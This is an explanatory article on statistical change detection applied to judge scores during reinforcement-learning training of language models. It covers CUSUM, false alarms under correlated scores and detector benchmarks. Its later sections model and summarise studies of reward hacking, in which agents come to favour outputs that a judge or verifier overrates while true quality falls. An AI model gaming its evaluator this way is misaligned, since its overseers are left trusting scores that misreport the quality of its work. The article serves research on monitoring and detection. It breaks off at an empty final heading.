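# Change detection on judge scores when the learner causes the drift

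## What does a streaming change detector do, and what does it assume?

Change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to notice, while data are still arriving, that the process producing them has changed. It began in factory quality control in the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart plotted measurements of manufactured goods and looked for points outside preset limits. Engineers now apply its methods to radar, power networks, computer intrusion and epidemics. A streaming change detector takes observations one at a time and, after each, either raises an alarm or waits for the next.

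Training AI models produces one such stream. Many language models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output for a prompt, a second system gives the output a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is the agent, and its policy is the distribution of outputs it gives to each prompt. The second system is the judge, which may be a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or a language model with written scoring instructions. The judge's scores, in the order the agent produces the outputs, form the score stream.

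A team has good reason to monitor that stream, because people can read only a small fraction of what an agent writes during training, while the judge scores every output. The team wants to know true quality, the verdict that careful human assessment would give, and uses the judge score as a stand-in. A sudden move in the scores may mean that someone has replaced the judge with a new version, that the mix of prompts has shifted, that training has become unstable, or that the agent has found a kind of output that the judge overrates. The team could not tell from an alarm which of these had happened, but it would know when to look. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring a language model in use by reducing each interaction to a score for reliability, safety or some other property and applying an alarm rule to the sequence. Training against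 a judge is a harder case because the scores also drive changes in the agent.

### The change-point problem

Wang and Xie (2022) give the standard model in *Sequential change-point detection*. Observations x₁, x₂, x₃, … arrive in order. They are drawn independently, from one distribution, f₀, before some time v and from another, f₁, starting at v. The time v is fixed but unknown, and it is infinite if the change never happens. At each step, the detector uses the observations so far to decide whether to stop and raise an alarm. For a judge that scores between 0 and 1, f₀ might have a mean of 0.60 and f₁ a mean of 0.70.

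An alarm before v is a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm is an awkward measure here because v has no probability distribution and the detector may run for a very long time. E. S. Page, who introduced the CUSUM procedure in 1954, instead used the average run length, which is the expected number of samples before the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Its reciprocal is the false alarm rate. With independent data, the waiting time for a false CUSUM alarm is roughly geometric, so a detector with an average run length of 10,000 raises a false alarm within the first 1,000 scores about 10% of the time, and within the first 10,000 about 63% of the time.

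Detection delay is the number of samples between the change and the alarm. It depends on when the change happens and on the data just before it. In general, no single detector has the shortest delay for every change time at a given false alarm rate (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). Theorists therefore use a worst-case delay, which has two main versions. Gary Lorden's, from 1971, takes the worst change time and the worst observations before it. Moshe Pollak's, from 1985, also takes the worst change time but averages over the earlier observations, given that the detector has not yet raised an alarm. Both are still used. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) replaces the average delay with the probability of an alarm within a fixed window after the change, but it keeps Lorden-type and Pollak-type forms of the problem and still controls false alarms through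 the average run length.

### CUSUM, step by step

Shewhart's original chart tests each measurement separately, so it works well for large jumps but badly for small ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a sequence with standard deviation 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th sample. The change isn't visible in a plot, but a procedure that accumulates evidence across samples detects it after about 500 more.

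CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, accumulates evidence in the form of log-likelihood ratios. For each observation it computes

zₜ = log( f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ) ),

which is positive when the observation is more probable under f₁ and negative when it is more probable under f₀. Before the change zₜ is negative on average, and after the change it is positive on average, so a plain running total would sink and then turn upwards. The total might by then have sunk a long way, and the climb back would waste time. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

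Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ), starting from W₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold b. Because Wₜ resets at zero, it equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting points v of the change, so the recursion searches over every v while storing a single number.

When both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ, and the mean rises from μ₀ by an amount δ, the log-likelihood ratio is a constant, δ/σ², times (xₜ − μ₀ − δ/2). Dividing by that constant gives the form that quality engineers use:

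Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), with k = δ/2.

Here k is the allowance, the amount by which a score must exceed the baseline mean before it counts as evidence of a change. The alarm threshold on this scale is h = bσ²/δ. Commercial software uses the same two parameters. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls h the "decision interval". SigmaXL's template starts with k at half a standard deviation, to catch shifts of one standard deviation quickly, and h at five standard deviations.

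With a baseline mean of 0.60 and a shift of 0.10, the allowance is 0.05 and the detector compares every score with 0.65. If the next four scores are 0.70, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.80, the first raises the sum from zero to 0.05. The second would take it to −0.05, so the detector resets it to zero. The third brings it to 0.25 and the fourth to 0.40. On unchanged data the sum loses 0.05 per score on average and keeps returning to zero, while after a shift of 0.10 it gains an average of 0.05 per score. A shift of 0.20 would add an average of 0.15 per score and set off the alarm about three times as fast. A rise of less than 0.05 leaves the average step negative, so only a chance run of high scores sets off the alarm, however long the rise lasts. A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls in the score.

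Setting up CUSUM requires f₀ and f₁, but a team rarely knows f₁. The usual remedy is to design for the smallest shift worth catching. Wang and Xie also review versions that estimate the new distribution as the data come in, some of which need much more memory and computation.

### Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

Machine-learning practitioners call the same problem concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution of a model's inputs and the correct labels. Three detectors recur in the concept-drift literature.

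Page–Hinkley is closely related to CUSUM. It subtracts the running mean of all the data so far, plus a small tolerance, from each observation and sums the results without any reset. It raises an alarm when this sum exceeds its own minimum by more than a set threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that a running sum minus its minimum is another way of writing CUSUM, so the real difference is that Page–Hinkley compares scores with a moving average instead of a baseline fixed in advance. The user therefore doesn't have to specify μ₀, but a slow climb in the scores also raises the average and makes the test less sensitive.

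DDM, the Drift Detection Method, monitors a classifier's error rate. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the system starts training a replacement model when the error rate rises significantly to a warning level, and switches to that model when the rate reaches a higher drift level. These levels are usually two and three standard deviations above the lowest error rate recorded.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and checks the ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than a computed threshold, ADWIN drops the older part and reports a change. The window therefore grows while the mean is stable and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced the method in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* and proved bounds on its false positives and false negatives. The user sets a confidence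 parameter δ (unrelated to the shift above). If the mean has stayed constant within the window, the chance of a false cut at any one step is at most δ. With δ = 0.002, this bound allows an average of up to 20 false alarms per 10,000 scores, which is a much weaker guarantee than an average run length of 10,000.

Detectors built on error rates need correct labels, which in a training run would be human verdicts that the team cannot afford to collect at scale. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, addressed the same shortage in ordinary classification. They fed ADWIN a model's own uncertainty in place of its errors, on seven real-world data streams, and retrained the model at each alarm. On a stream of electricity prices, retraining raised a plain neural network's score on a correlation measure of accuracy (1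 is perfect) from 0.178 to 0.424. A stand-in signal can therefore be useful, but the evidence is weaker than this gain implies, because on two of the seven streams the same number of retrainings at evenly spaced times gave noticeably better results than retraining at the alarms. They also set δ anywhere from 0.1 down to 10⁻²⁰ depending on the stream, so they seem to have used it more as a tuning parameter than as a literal error probability.

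### How long detection takes

The classical theory ties delay to the average run length through one measure of how different the two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀ is the average log-likelihood ratio when the data come from f₁:

D(f₁‖f₀) = E₁[ log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) ].

D is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. It is also the average amount that CUSUM gains per observation after the change, so a sum that starts at zero needs about b/D observations to reach the threshold b.

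The other half of the calculation is the choice of b. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, retrace Lorden's argument, which treats CUSUM as a family of one-sided tests, with a new test starting at every observation. Suppose that each test, on unchanged data, has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever stopping. Lorden proved that the earliest stop in the whole family then comes, on average, after at least γ observations. A threshold of b = log γ (the natural logarithm) achieves this for CUSUM, and so

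detection delay ≈ log γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

where γ is the average run length. Lorden also showed that no detector with that average run length can do better in the worst case, to a first approximation that improves as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM, with its threshold tuned to give an average run length of exactly γ, is strictly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ.

For example, scores might have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and a mean that shifts by δ = 0.1. The divergence between two normal distributions with equal spread is δ²/(2σ²), which here is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125. With an average run length γ of 10,000, log γ is 9.21 and the delay is 9.21/0.125, or about 74 scores. The engineers' form of the recursion gives the same delay, because its threshold is 3.68 in units of score and its sum gains an average of 0.05 per score after the shift.

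The figure of 74 is a first-order estimate and errs on the high side. A sharper approximation due to David Siegmund puts the average time to an alarm at

(e^(−2mB) + 2mB − 1) / (2m²),

where m is the average step of the sum and B is the threshold plus 1.166, both in standard deviations of the score. By this formula a threshold of log γ gives an average run length nearer 140,000 than 10,000, with a delay of about 70. Lowering b to about 6.6 brings the average run length down to 10,000 and the delay to about 49.

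Delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. In the first-order formula, multiplying the average run length by ten adds about 18 scores of delay. Small shifts take much longer to detect because the divergence depends on the square of the shift. Halving the shift from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the delay from 74 scores to about 295.

### What the guarantees assume

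Each of these results depends on some or all of four assumptions: there is a stable period before the change, the samples are independent, the change time does not depend on the data, and the data source is not affected by the detector or by how anyone uses its output.

The false-alarm guarantee depends most on the stable period. The average run length is calculated as if data from f₀ continued forever, and the threshold of log γ works because the ratio f₁/f₀ has a mean of exactly 1 on such data. Even a modest error in the baseline can break this guarantee. If the unchanged scores in the worked example average 0.65 instead of 0.60, an error of a quarter of a standard deviation, the sum has no downward drift, and Siegmund's formula gives an average run length of only about 380 at the same threshold. CUSUM's delay guarantee depends less on the stable period, because the sum is at least zero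 when the change occurs, whatever came before. ADWIN needs no baseline in advance, but its false-positive bound requires a constant mean within the window. A steadily improving agent's scores have neither a fixed baseline nor a constant mean.

Nearly every proof assumes independent data. Wang and Xie derive CUSUM's average run length by splitting the path of the sum into cycles, each ending in a return to zero or an alarm. This works because independent data make the cycles independent and identically distributed. Their delay calculation uses Wald's identity, which says that the expected total of a randomly stopped sum equals the expected number of terms times the expected size of each, for independent terms with a common distribution. DDM's warning levels treat errors as independent coin tosses, and ADWIN's bound comes from an inequality for averages of independent, bounded values. Correlated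 scores can therefore produce false alarms far more often than the threshold implies. However, Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that the logarithmic formula still holds for some dependent data, if the average log-likelihood ratio settles to a constant. The ratio must then use the probability of each score given all earlier ones, which nobody can write down for an agent in the middle of training.

The change time affects what a delay figure means, but not the average run length, which concerns data that never change. In *Sequential change detection revisited*, Moustakides (2008) lets the probability of a change at each step depend on everything observed so far. Lorden's criterion covers changes that this history triggers, whereas Pollak's criterion and Albert Shiryaev's older Bayesian one cover only changes whose probability does not depend on it. Critics had called Lorden's measure too pessimistic.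 Moustakides answers that the criteria describe different situations, and that Lorden's suits cases where the observations carry information about what sets off the change. Training against a judge is such a case, because a run of high scores for one trick pushes the agent to use it more. For CUSUM on independent data, Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the worst-case delay is the same under Lorden's and Pollak's criteria. The distinction matters more in experiments, where Moustakides warns that simulations which insert a change at an arbitrary moment adopt the narrower model, in which the change does not depend on the observations, and favour detectors designed for it.

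The assumption that the source does not react is usually left implicit in the notation, where f₀ and f₁ are fixed distributions and the only event is a single switch from one to the other. The average run length depends on this assumption because f₀ must stay the same whatever the earlier scores were. The delay formula depends on it because the sum must keep gaining D per step, on average, from the change until the alarm. Lorden's criterion also requires it, since it lets past data determine when the switch happens but not how the data are distributed afterwards. An agent in training violates the assumption at every update, because the scores of one batch alter the policy that produces the next batch. Xie suggests that for language models the relevant event may be a change in the distribution of each score given the past, possibly one that continues after it begins. That distribution is supposed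 to change during training, so a team has to decide which changes count as normal learning before an average run length is meaningful.

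## What happens to false alarms when scores depend on earlier scores?

Even if a team freezes an agent, so that no score can influence a later output, its judge scores may still be correlated. Prompts can arrive grouped by subject, with a run of easy ones before a run of hard ones, and training systems often sample several outputs for the same prompt. A change detector that assumes independent scores will then raise more false alarms than its settings imply, even though neither the agent nor the judge has changed.

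### Correlated scores make an average noisier

Take a window of n scores with standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between consecutive scores, and let the correlation fade geometrically, to ρ² for scores two apart, ρ³ for scores three apart, and so on. The variance of the window's mean includes the covariance of every pair of scores:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − d/n) ρᵈ] ≈ (σ²/n) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ),

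where the sum runs over the gaps d from 1 to n − 1. The approximation holds when the window is much longer than the correlation lasts. For independent scores the variance is σ²/n, so positive correlation inflates it by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, and a window of 300 scores estimates the mean no better than 100 independent scores would.

A two-sided 5% test rejects when the mean lies more than 1.96 standard errors from its baseline. At ρ = 0.5, the true standard error is √3, or about 1.73, times the one the team calculates by treating the scores as independent. The cut-off is then only 1.13 true standard errors from the baseline, and a normally distributed mean falls outside that range by chance about 26% of the time. This false alarm rate is 11% at ρ = 0.2 and 65% at ρ = 0.9.

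Dependence between scores raises CUSUM's false alarm rate more, because its average run length grows exponentially with the threshold. If the sum behaves like a random walk with three times the variance, the average run length in the earlier example falls from about 140,000 scores to about 600 under Siegmund's formula.

Correlations in real data often fade more slowly than this model assumes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) derives the inflation factor for an average that multiplies the weight of old data by α at each step. The factor is 1 + 2 Σ αᵈρ_d, where ρ_d is the correlation at gap d, and for geometric correlations it approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) as α approaches 1. Measured on the errors of classifiers trained once and then frozen, it was 1.04 on Airlines (flight records) but 8.8 on Elec2 (half-hourly records from an electricity market).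 At 8.8, a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm about half the time. The correlation between neighbouring values was a poor guide to the factor. For the classifier's recall on Elec2 (the share of positive cases it catches), the geometric formula gave 5.3, while the measured correlations at all gaps up to 1,500 gave 20.8.

### Testing again after every score

Independent scores also produce too many false alarms if the team repeats a fixed-level test whenever a new score arrives. The 5% is the probability of a false alarm at one look. With k looks at separate windows, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% after 10 looks and 95% after 60. Windows that move forward one score at a time share most of their data, so false alarms come in clusters and the probability rises more slowly per look. It still approaches 1 because new data keep arriving. Testing all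 the data so far, instead of a window, only slows the rise. For normal data, the probability is about 19% after 10 equally spaced looks and 37% after 100.

A rolling z-test on judge scores has this fault, and so do many published drift detectors. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) defines the false-alarm probability at a single time step, so it does not control the probability over a whole run. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017) proposes a detector that compares a classifier's recent weighted accuracy with the highest value so far. It takes its threshold from an inequality for one function of independent variables, then applies that threshold at every new observation. The highest value can only rise between resets, so the gap between it and recent accuracy tends to widen as the run gets longer, even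 on unchanged data.

Prati and de Faria measured how repeated testing affects false alarms on simulated streams with independent errors. Their test had a nominal false-alarm probability of about 0.27% per step. Over runs of 1,000 to 3,000 steps, the probability of at least one false alarm was between 8% and 68%, depending on how quickly the detector discounted old data. Keeping that probability at 5% per run required a higher threshold for longer runs. In one configuration, the nominal threshold was 11.83, while the calibrated threshold was 12.0 for 1,000 steps and 20.8 for 3,000.

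A Bonferroni correction, which divides the test level by the number of tests, also controls the probability of a false alarm over a whole run, but the team must fix the run's length in advance and accept a less sensitive test. For 10,000 tests at an overall level of 5%, the cut-off rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.56. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of daily tests and reported that the correction reduced false alarms but made the tests somewhat less sensitive. This is weak evidence, because Singh corrected for the number of data features rather than the number of days, and the detailed tables list the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction.

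### Does drift itself create dependence?

Read (2018), in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, argued that a stream with concept drift cannot consist of independent samples. In the proof, Cₜ is the concept at time t, equal to 0 before the change at time τ and 1 from then on. Under independence, Cₜ₋₁ would carry no information about Cₜ. But the old concept doesn't return after the change, so the probability that Cₜ = 0 given that Cₜ₋₁ = 1 is zero, while the unconditional probability that Cₜ = 0 is not. Because the concept isn't observed directly, Read sums over its possible values, and this sum links each observation to the one before.

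The argument needs τ to be random. If the change comes at a fixed time, such as the 5,000th score, the unconditional probability that Cₜ = 0 is 1 before the change and 0 after it. After the change, the two probabilities Read contrasts are both zero, and up to the change the condition Cₜ₋₁ = 1 never occurs. The scores can then follow the standard change-point model, in which samples are independent but not identically distributed. Not knowing a fixed τ doesn't make the scores depend on one another, so Read's point that τ is unobserved supports the lemma only for an observer who gives τ a probability distribution.

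Suppose the mean score is 0.60 before a random change time τ and 0.70 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around either mean. If two scores are equally likely to both fall before τ or both fall after it, uncertainty about the mean adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to their covariance and to the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.0025/0.0425, or about 0.06. A fixed τ can produce the same estimate from independent scores. If the mean shifts halfway through a long record and an analyst subtracts one overall average from all the scores, the estimated correlation between nearby scores is again about 0.06. The analyst may therefore be unable to tell from a single record whether the scores are correlated or their mean has moved.

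Synthetic benchmarks fit the fixed-τ case. *CaDrift* (2026) applied the Ljung–Box test, which checks many autocorrelations at once, to three popular generators of drifting streams (RandomRBF, SEA and Sine). It found no serial correlation in features or labels, despite the drift events. The test covered only linear correlation up to 20 steps apart, so it doesn't prove independence. Still, a detector's false-alarm record on such streams is a poor guide to how it will behave on correlated data.

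Read's lemma has less bearing on false alarms than on prediction. False alarms come from correlation that exists while nothing is changing, and in a stream that never changes, Cₜ is constant and creates no dependence.

### Standard detectors on stationary and real streams

In recent benchmarks, detectors often raise false alarms even on stationary data. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested several detectors on synthetic streams of 20,000 samples, with ten random seeds per stream type. The error-based detectors monitored the mistakes of a logistic model that kept learning. At its default settings, DDM raised a false alarm on 80% of the stationary runs. Oda then used separate stationary streams to look for settings with no false alarms, and found none for DDM among those tried. Page–Hinkley had one, but at that threshold it missed every change in the SEA streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of them.

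Ten runs give only a rough estimate, because alarms in eight of them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Zero false alarms is also a strict standard, and Oda was comparing these detectors with a new detector. DDM probably failed because it compares the current error rate with the lowest on record, so a lucky early stretch can set a baseline that the ordinary error rate later exceeds.

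False-alarm rates also depend on the learner that supplies the errors. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran detectors on one synthetic stream with three different classifiers. The average gap between DDM's false alarms was 238,456 samples with a naive Bayes classifier, 23,130 with an adaptive decision tree and 1,408 with an ordinary incremental tree. ADWIN's average gap ranged only from 4,365 to 9,728. The stream contained gradual drifts, so whether an alarm counts as late or false depends partly on the scoring rules. Even so, DDM's 170-fold range means that a team can't apply a false-alarm rate measured with one learner to another.

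Prati and de Faria built streams from real records in the Elec2 and Airlines datasets and kept the classifiers frozen. They either drew the records at random within each class or kept them in their original order. Their detector monitored recall and specificity (the share of negative cases that the classifier labels correctly), with a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm probability per run on the randomly drawn streams. With the same threshold, the detector raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on the streams in original order, which contained no artificial change.

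Shuffling removes serial correlation, but it also spreads any real drift evenly through the stream, so either effect could explain the difference. To separate the two effects, Prati and de Faria divided the detector's deviations by the square root of the estimated inflation factor. The false-alarm probability of their main detector fell from 0.99 to between 0.22 and 0.25 on Elec2, and from between 0.73 and 0.78 to between 0.45 and 0.51 on Airlines. They attribute the decrease to dependence and the rest to real drift in the data, which means some of the alarms counted as false were correct. The split is approximate because they estimated the correlations after subtracting a moving average of 1,001 values, and any drift that remained would have counted as correlation.

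### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to estimate the inflation factor and widen the standard error to match, the same correction that Prati and de Faria used as a diagnostic. In their tests, this lowered the probability of detecting an artificial fault in the classifier's inputs from 0.91–0.97 to 0.09–0.29 on the Elec2 stream, and from 0.91–0.95 to 0.60–0.81 on Airlines.

Some loss of power is unavoidable because correlated scores carry less information about their mean. For normal scores with geometric correlation, evidence accumulates more slowly by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), even with a likelihood ratio that uses the exact value of ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the first-order delay in the earlier example rises from 74 scores to about 221.

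Block calibration doesn't require a formula for the correlations. The team cuts a stable history of scores into blocks longer than the dependence lasts, then sets the threshold from the variation between blocks or resamples whole blocks to simulate unchanged streams. Long dependence leaves few blocks. If each had to span 1,500 records, all of Elec2 would yield only 30, too few to estimate a low false alarm rate. Prati and de Faria calibrated thresholds on streams in their original order, which also preserves the dependence. This eliminated the false alarms but also removed almost all power to detect the artificial fault. Blocks don't correct for repeated testing either, and Oda calls a fixed-level test at every block invalid for continuous monitoring.

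A third approach models the correlation and tests the residuals. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, use an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on a few previous values plus independent noise. With one previous value, the residual is yₜ = xₜ − ρxₜ₋₁. When the mean rises by δ, the first residual after the change rises by δ and later ones by (1 − ρ)δ. An ordinary detector applied to the residuals looks for a constant shift, so it makes poor use of the first residual. Fan and colleagues' likelihood ratio accounts for the different shift in the first residual.

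They compared this method with a detector that assumes independence but uses a higher threshold to control false alarms. On one telecommunications stream of about 800,000 observations, their method reported 4,030 changes and the other detector reported 889. For changes that both found, the average delay was 1.9 observations with their method and 29.3 with the other. The stream had no verified change times, so some of the additional detections may be false alarms, but the shorter delays on shared detections suggest a real gain in power. In their simulations, when correlation was strong and the change-free period for estimating the model was short, their method detected changes more slowly than the detector that ignored correlation.

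All of these remedies assume that the dependence in a past stretch of data matches the dependence in future data. Prati and de Faria found that a 600-step warm-up missed the longer correlations and left the false-alarm probability between 0.56 and 0.74. A longer stretch helps only if the dependence stays the same. If a team corrects for ρ = 0.5 and the correlation later rises to 0.8, the true inflation factor goes from 3 to 9, and the corrected 5% test again rejects 26% of the time. A training update can change how similar successive outputs are, for example when the agent settles on a few styles of answer. Collecting more past scores doesn't solve this, because the older scores came from policies the agent no longer follows.

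## How does an agent that trains against a judge change its own score stream?

Training on past scores changes the distribution that an agent's later scores come from. A frozen agent's scores may be correlated, but they all come from one fixed distribution.

### The training loop

Write θₜ for the agent's parameters at step t, π_θₜ for its policy, and r(x, y) for the score the judge gives to output y on prompt x. Each step has three parts:

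- Yₜ ~ π_θₜ(· | Xₜ): the agent samples outputs for the prompts Xₜ.
- Sₜ = r(Xₜ, Yₜ): the judge scores them.
- θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Xₜ, Yₜ, Sₜ): the training algorithm U computes new parameters.

Applying the last line recursively makes θₜ a function of the starting parameters and every earlier prompt, output and score. The policy is therefore predictable, meaning that the record up to step t − 1 determines it. The policy and the judge determine Fₜ, the distribution of Sₜ given the past, so Fₜ depends on every earlier score. The judge r has no time subscript because it doesn't change. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls this fixed-evaluator adaptation and distinguishes it from co-adaptation, in which people also revise the evaluator in response to the agent.

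*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) sets out U for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and gives each a weight, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If four outputs score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the fourth output gets a weight of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The weights are the same whether the fourth output is a better answer or a trick that the judge overrates, because only the scores enter the calculation.

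A standard detector tests the hypothesis that nothing has changed, which here means that Fₜ = F₁ at every step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies an idealised form of training against an automatic checker, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The mean reward then rises at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so it stays constant only where the gradient is zero and training has no effect. Real updates use noisy gradient estimates and can lower the mean by chance, but they still change the policy. The hypothesis is therefore false from the first update that affects the scores.

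An alarm on a learning agent is correct, but it gives the team almost no new information, since they started the run to raise the scores. The average run length isn't informative either, because it is calculated for scores that keep coming from F₁, which would happen only if the team set the learning rate to zero. A more powerful detector doesn't help, because it only detects the learning sooner.

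### A model with two behaviours

Suppose the agent has two ways of answering. The judge gives honest outputs 0.6 on average, which is also their true value. It gives exploiting outputs 0.9, although their true value is 0.2. If p is the share of exploiting outputs, then

mean judge score = 0.6 + 0.3p and true quality = 0.6 − 0.4p.

A simple law for how p changes is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which each type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The exploiting payoff exceeds the average by 0.9 − (0.6 + 0.3p) = 0.3(1 − p), so

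dp/dt = 0.3 p(1 − p).

The log-odds of exploiting, log(p/(1 − p)), therefore rise by exactly 0.3 per unit of time, which multiplies the odds by about 1.35. An initial share of 1% has log-odds of −4.6 and a share of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the share takes 4.6/0.3, or about 15 time units, to grow from 1% to 50%.

| Time | Exploiting share | Mean judge score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.603 | 0.596 |
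| 5 | 4% | 0.613 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| 15 | 48% | 0.743 | 0.410 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.841 | 0.279 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.896 | 0.205 |

Every rise of 0.03 in the mean judge score comes with a fall of 0.04 in true quality. Wahi treats this combination of a rising proxy and a falling true reward as the working sign of overoptimisation. In this model the gap between judge score and true quality is 0.7p, so it grows from almost nothing to about 0.7. A constant error would not cause this harm, because overrating every output by 0.3 would leave the difference between the behaviours, and therefore the dynamics, unchanged. Wahi makes the same point about picking the highest-scoring of several outputs, since an evaluator that adds a constant to the true reward still ranks them correctly.

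The length of a time unit depends on the training algorithm. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), an early link between the equation and policy-gradient learning, matched a discrete-time version of the equation to an update rule for simple softmax policies. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the continuous version from natural gradient ascent, which corrects each step for how strongly the parameters affect the output probabilities. Rad and colleagues obtain it as the small-step limit of updates that penalize moving far from the previous policy. For plain GRPO they derive a slower law, with [p(1 − p)]² in place of p(1 − p). If the reward gap stays at 0.3, the share then takes about 360 time units instead of 15 to rise from 1% to one half, and nearly half of that time passes before it reaches 2%. The scores would look flat for longer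 before visibly rising.

The climb also depends on the starting share. Under either law, a share of zero stays at zero, because training can only reinforce outputs that the agent sometimes produces. A share near 1% is realistic, since *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that 1.2% of its fine-tuning examples contained hacks that a leading model had written without being asked to. At 1%, a batch of 64 outputs contains no exploiting output about half the time. Chance therefore strongly affects when the climb begins, and two runs with identical settings can start climbing at different times. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift in a small population.

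### Which judge errors spread?

Rad and colleagues studied a judge that accepts or rejects each output. They summarise its errors with Youden's index, the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. In their model, incorrect outputs die out when the index is positive and take over when it is negative. Noise that leaves the index positive only slows learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, likewise finds that the index scales the training signal when errors depend only on whether an output is correct. If the scores of 0.6 and 0.9 in the two-behaviour model are acceptance rates, the judge's index is −0.3, so incorrect outputs would take over. Rad and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificial reward noise, and its accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when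 it was negative.

A positive index at the start of training does not rule out exploitation, however, because the index averages over all the incorrect outputs the agent currently produces. Suppose 79% of outputs are honest, 20% are ordinary mistakes that the judge accepts 10% of the time (with a true value of 0.1), and 1% are exploits with the values used above. The judge then accepts about 14% of incorrect outputs and 60% of honest ones, which gives an index of +0.46. Under replicator dynamics, true quality rises from 0.50 to a peak of 0.57 at about 5 time units as the mistakes disappear, then falls back to 0.50 at about 11 and to 0.39 at 15. The mean judge score rises throughout, from 0.50 to 0.76. The index falls during training because exploits make up a growing share of the incorrect outputs, so a measurement of the judge's accuracy on the initial policy soon becomes outdated.

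Moya and colleagues analyse a case that is less obviously dangerous, in which the verifier accepts every correct response and also accepts some incorrect ones, called hacks. Both kinds earn a reward of 1. If a is the share of responses the verifier accepts and q is the share of hacks among those, then the share of correct responses is a(1 − q). Its rate of change is

(1 − q)·da/dt − a·dq/dt.

The first term is the gain in correctness from higher acceptance, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift towards hacks. When the second term is larger, correctness falls while reward rises. For example, if a = 0.8 and q = 0.3, and both are rising by 0.01 per step, correctness gains 0.007 and loses 0.008 per step.

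Ordinary gradient ascent can produce that shift, although pure replicator dynamics would not, because they keep the ratio between equally rewarded behaviours constant. Moya and colleagues show that, for a policy with one correct, one hacked and one rejected response, the ratio of hacks to correct responses grows whenever hacks are already more common. In larger models the responses share parameters, which adds a second mechanism called leakage, where the update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct responses. Leakage can also be negative, favouring correct responses over hacks. The hacked share grows when the sum of leakage and the hacks' own contribution to the gradient is positive, and that contribution increases with the hacked share.

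In their simulations, the outcome depended on what share of accepted responses were hacks at the start. At 10%, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model on a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. By the end, 99.4% of the model's responses were accepted and 2.2% were correct. This result shows that the failure can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because they had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was 30% hacks.

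By contrast, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no increase in exploitation when training three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming tasks whose ordinary test suites accept some wrong programs. Over 400 GRPO steps, the share of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. This fits the case where exploits and honest answers earn equal rewards, since a wrong program that passes the tests earns no more than a right one. It is weaker evidence about judges with graded scores, which can score an exploit higher than an honest answer. Zhang also stresses that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the reward for it doesn't average out as random noise would.

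### Why scores alone cannot separate improvement from exploitation

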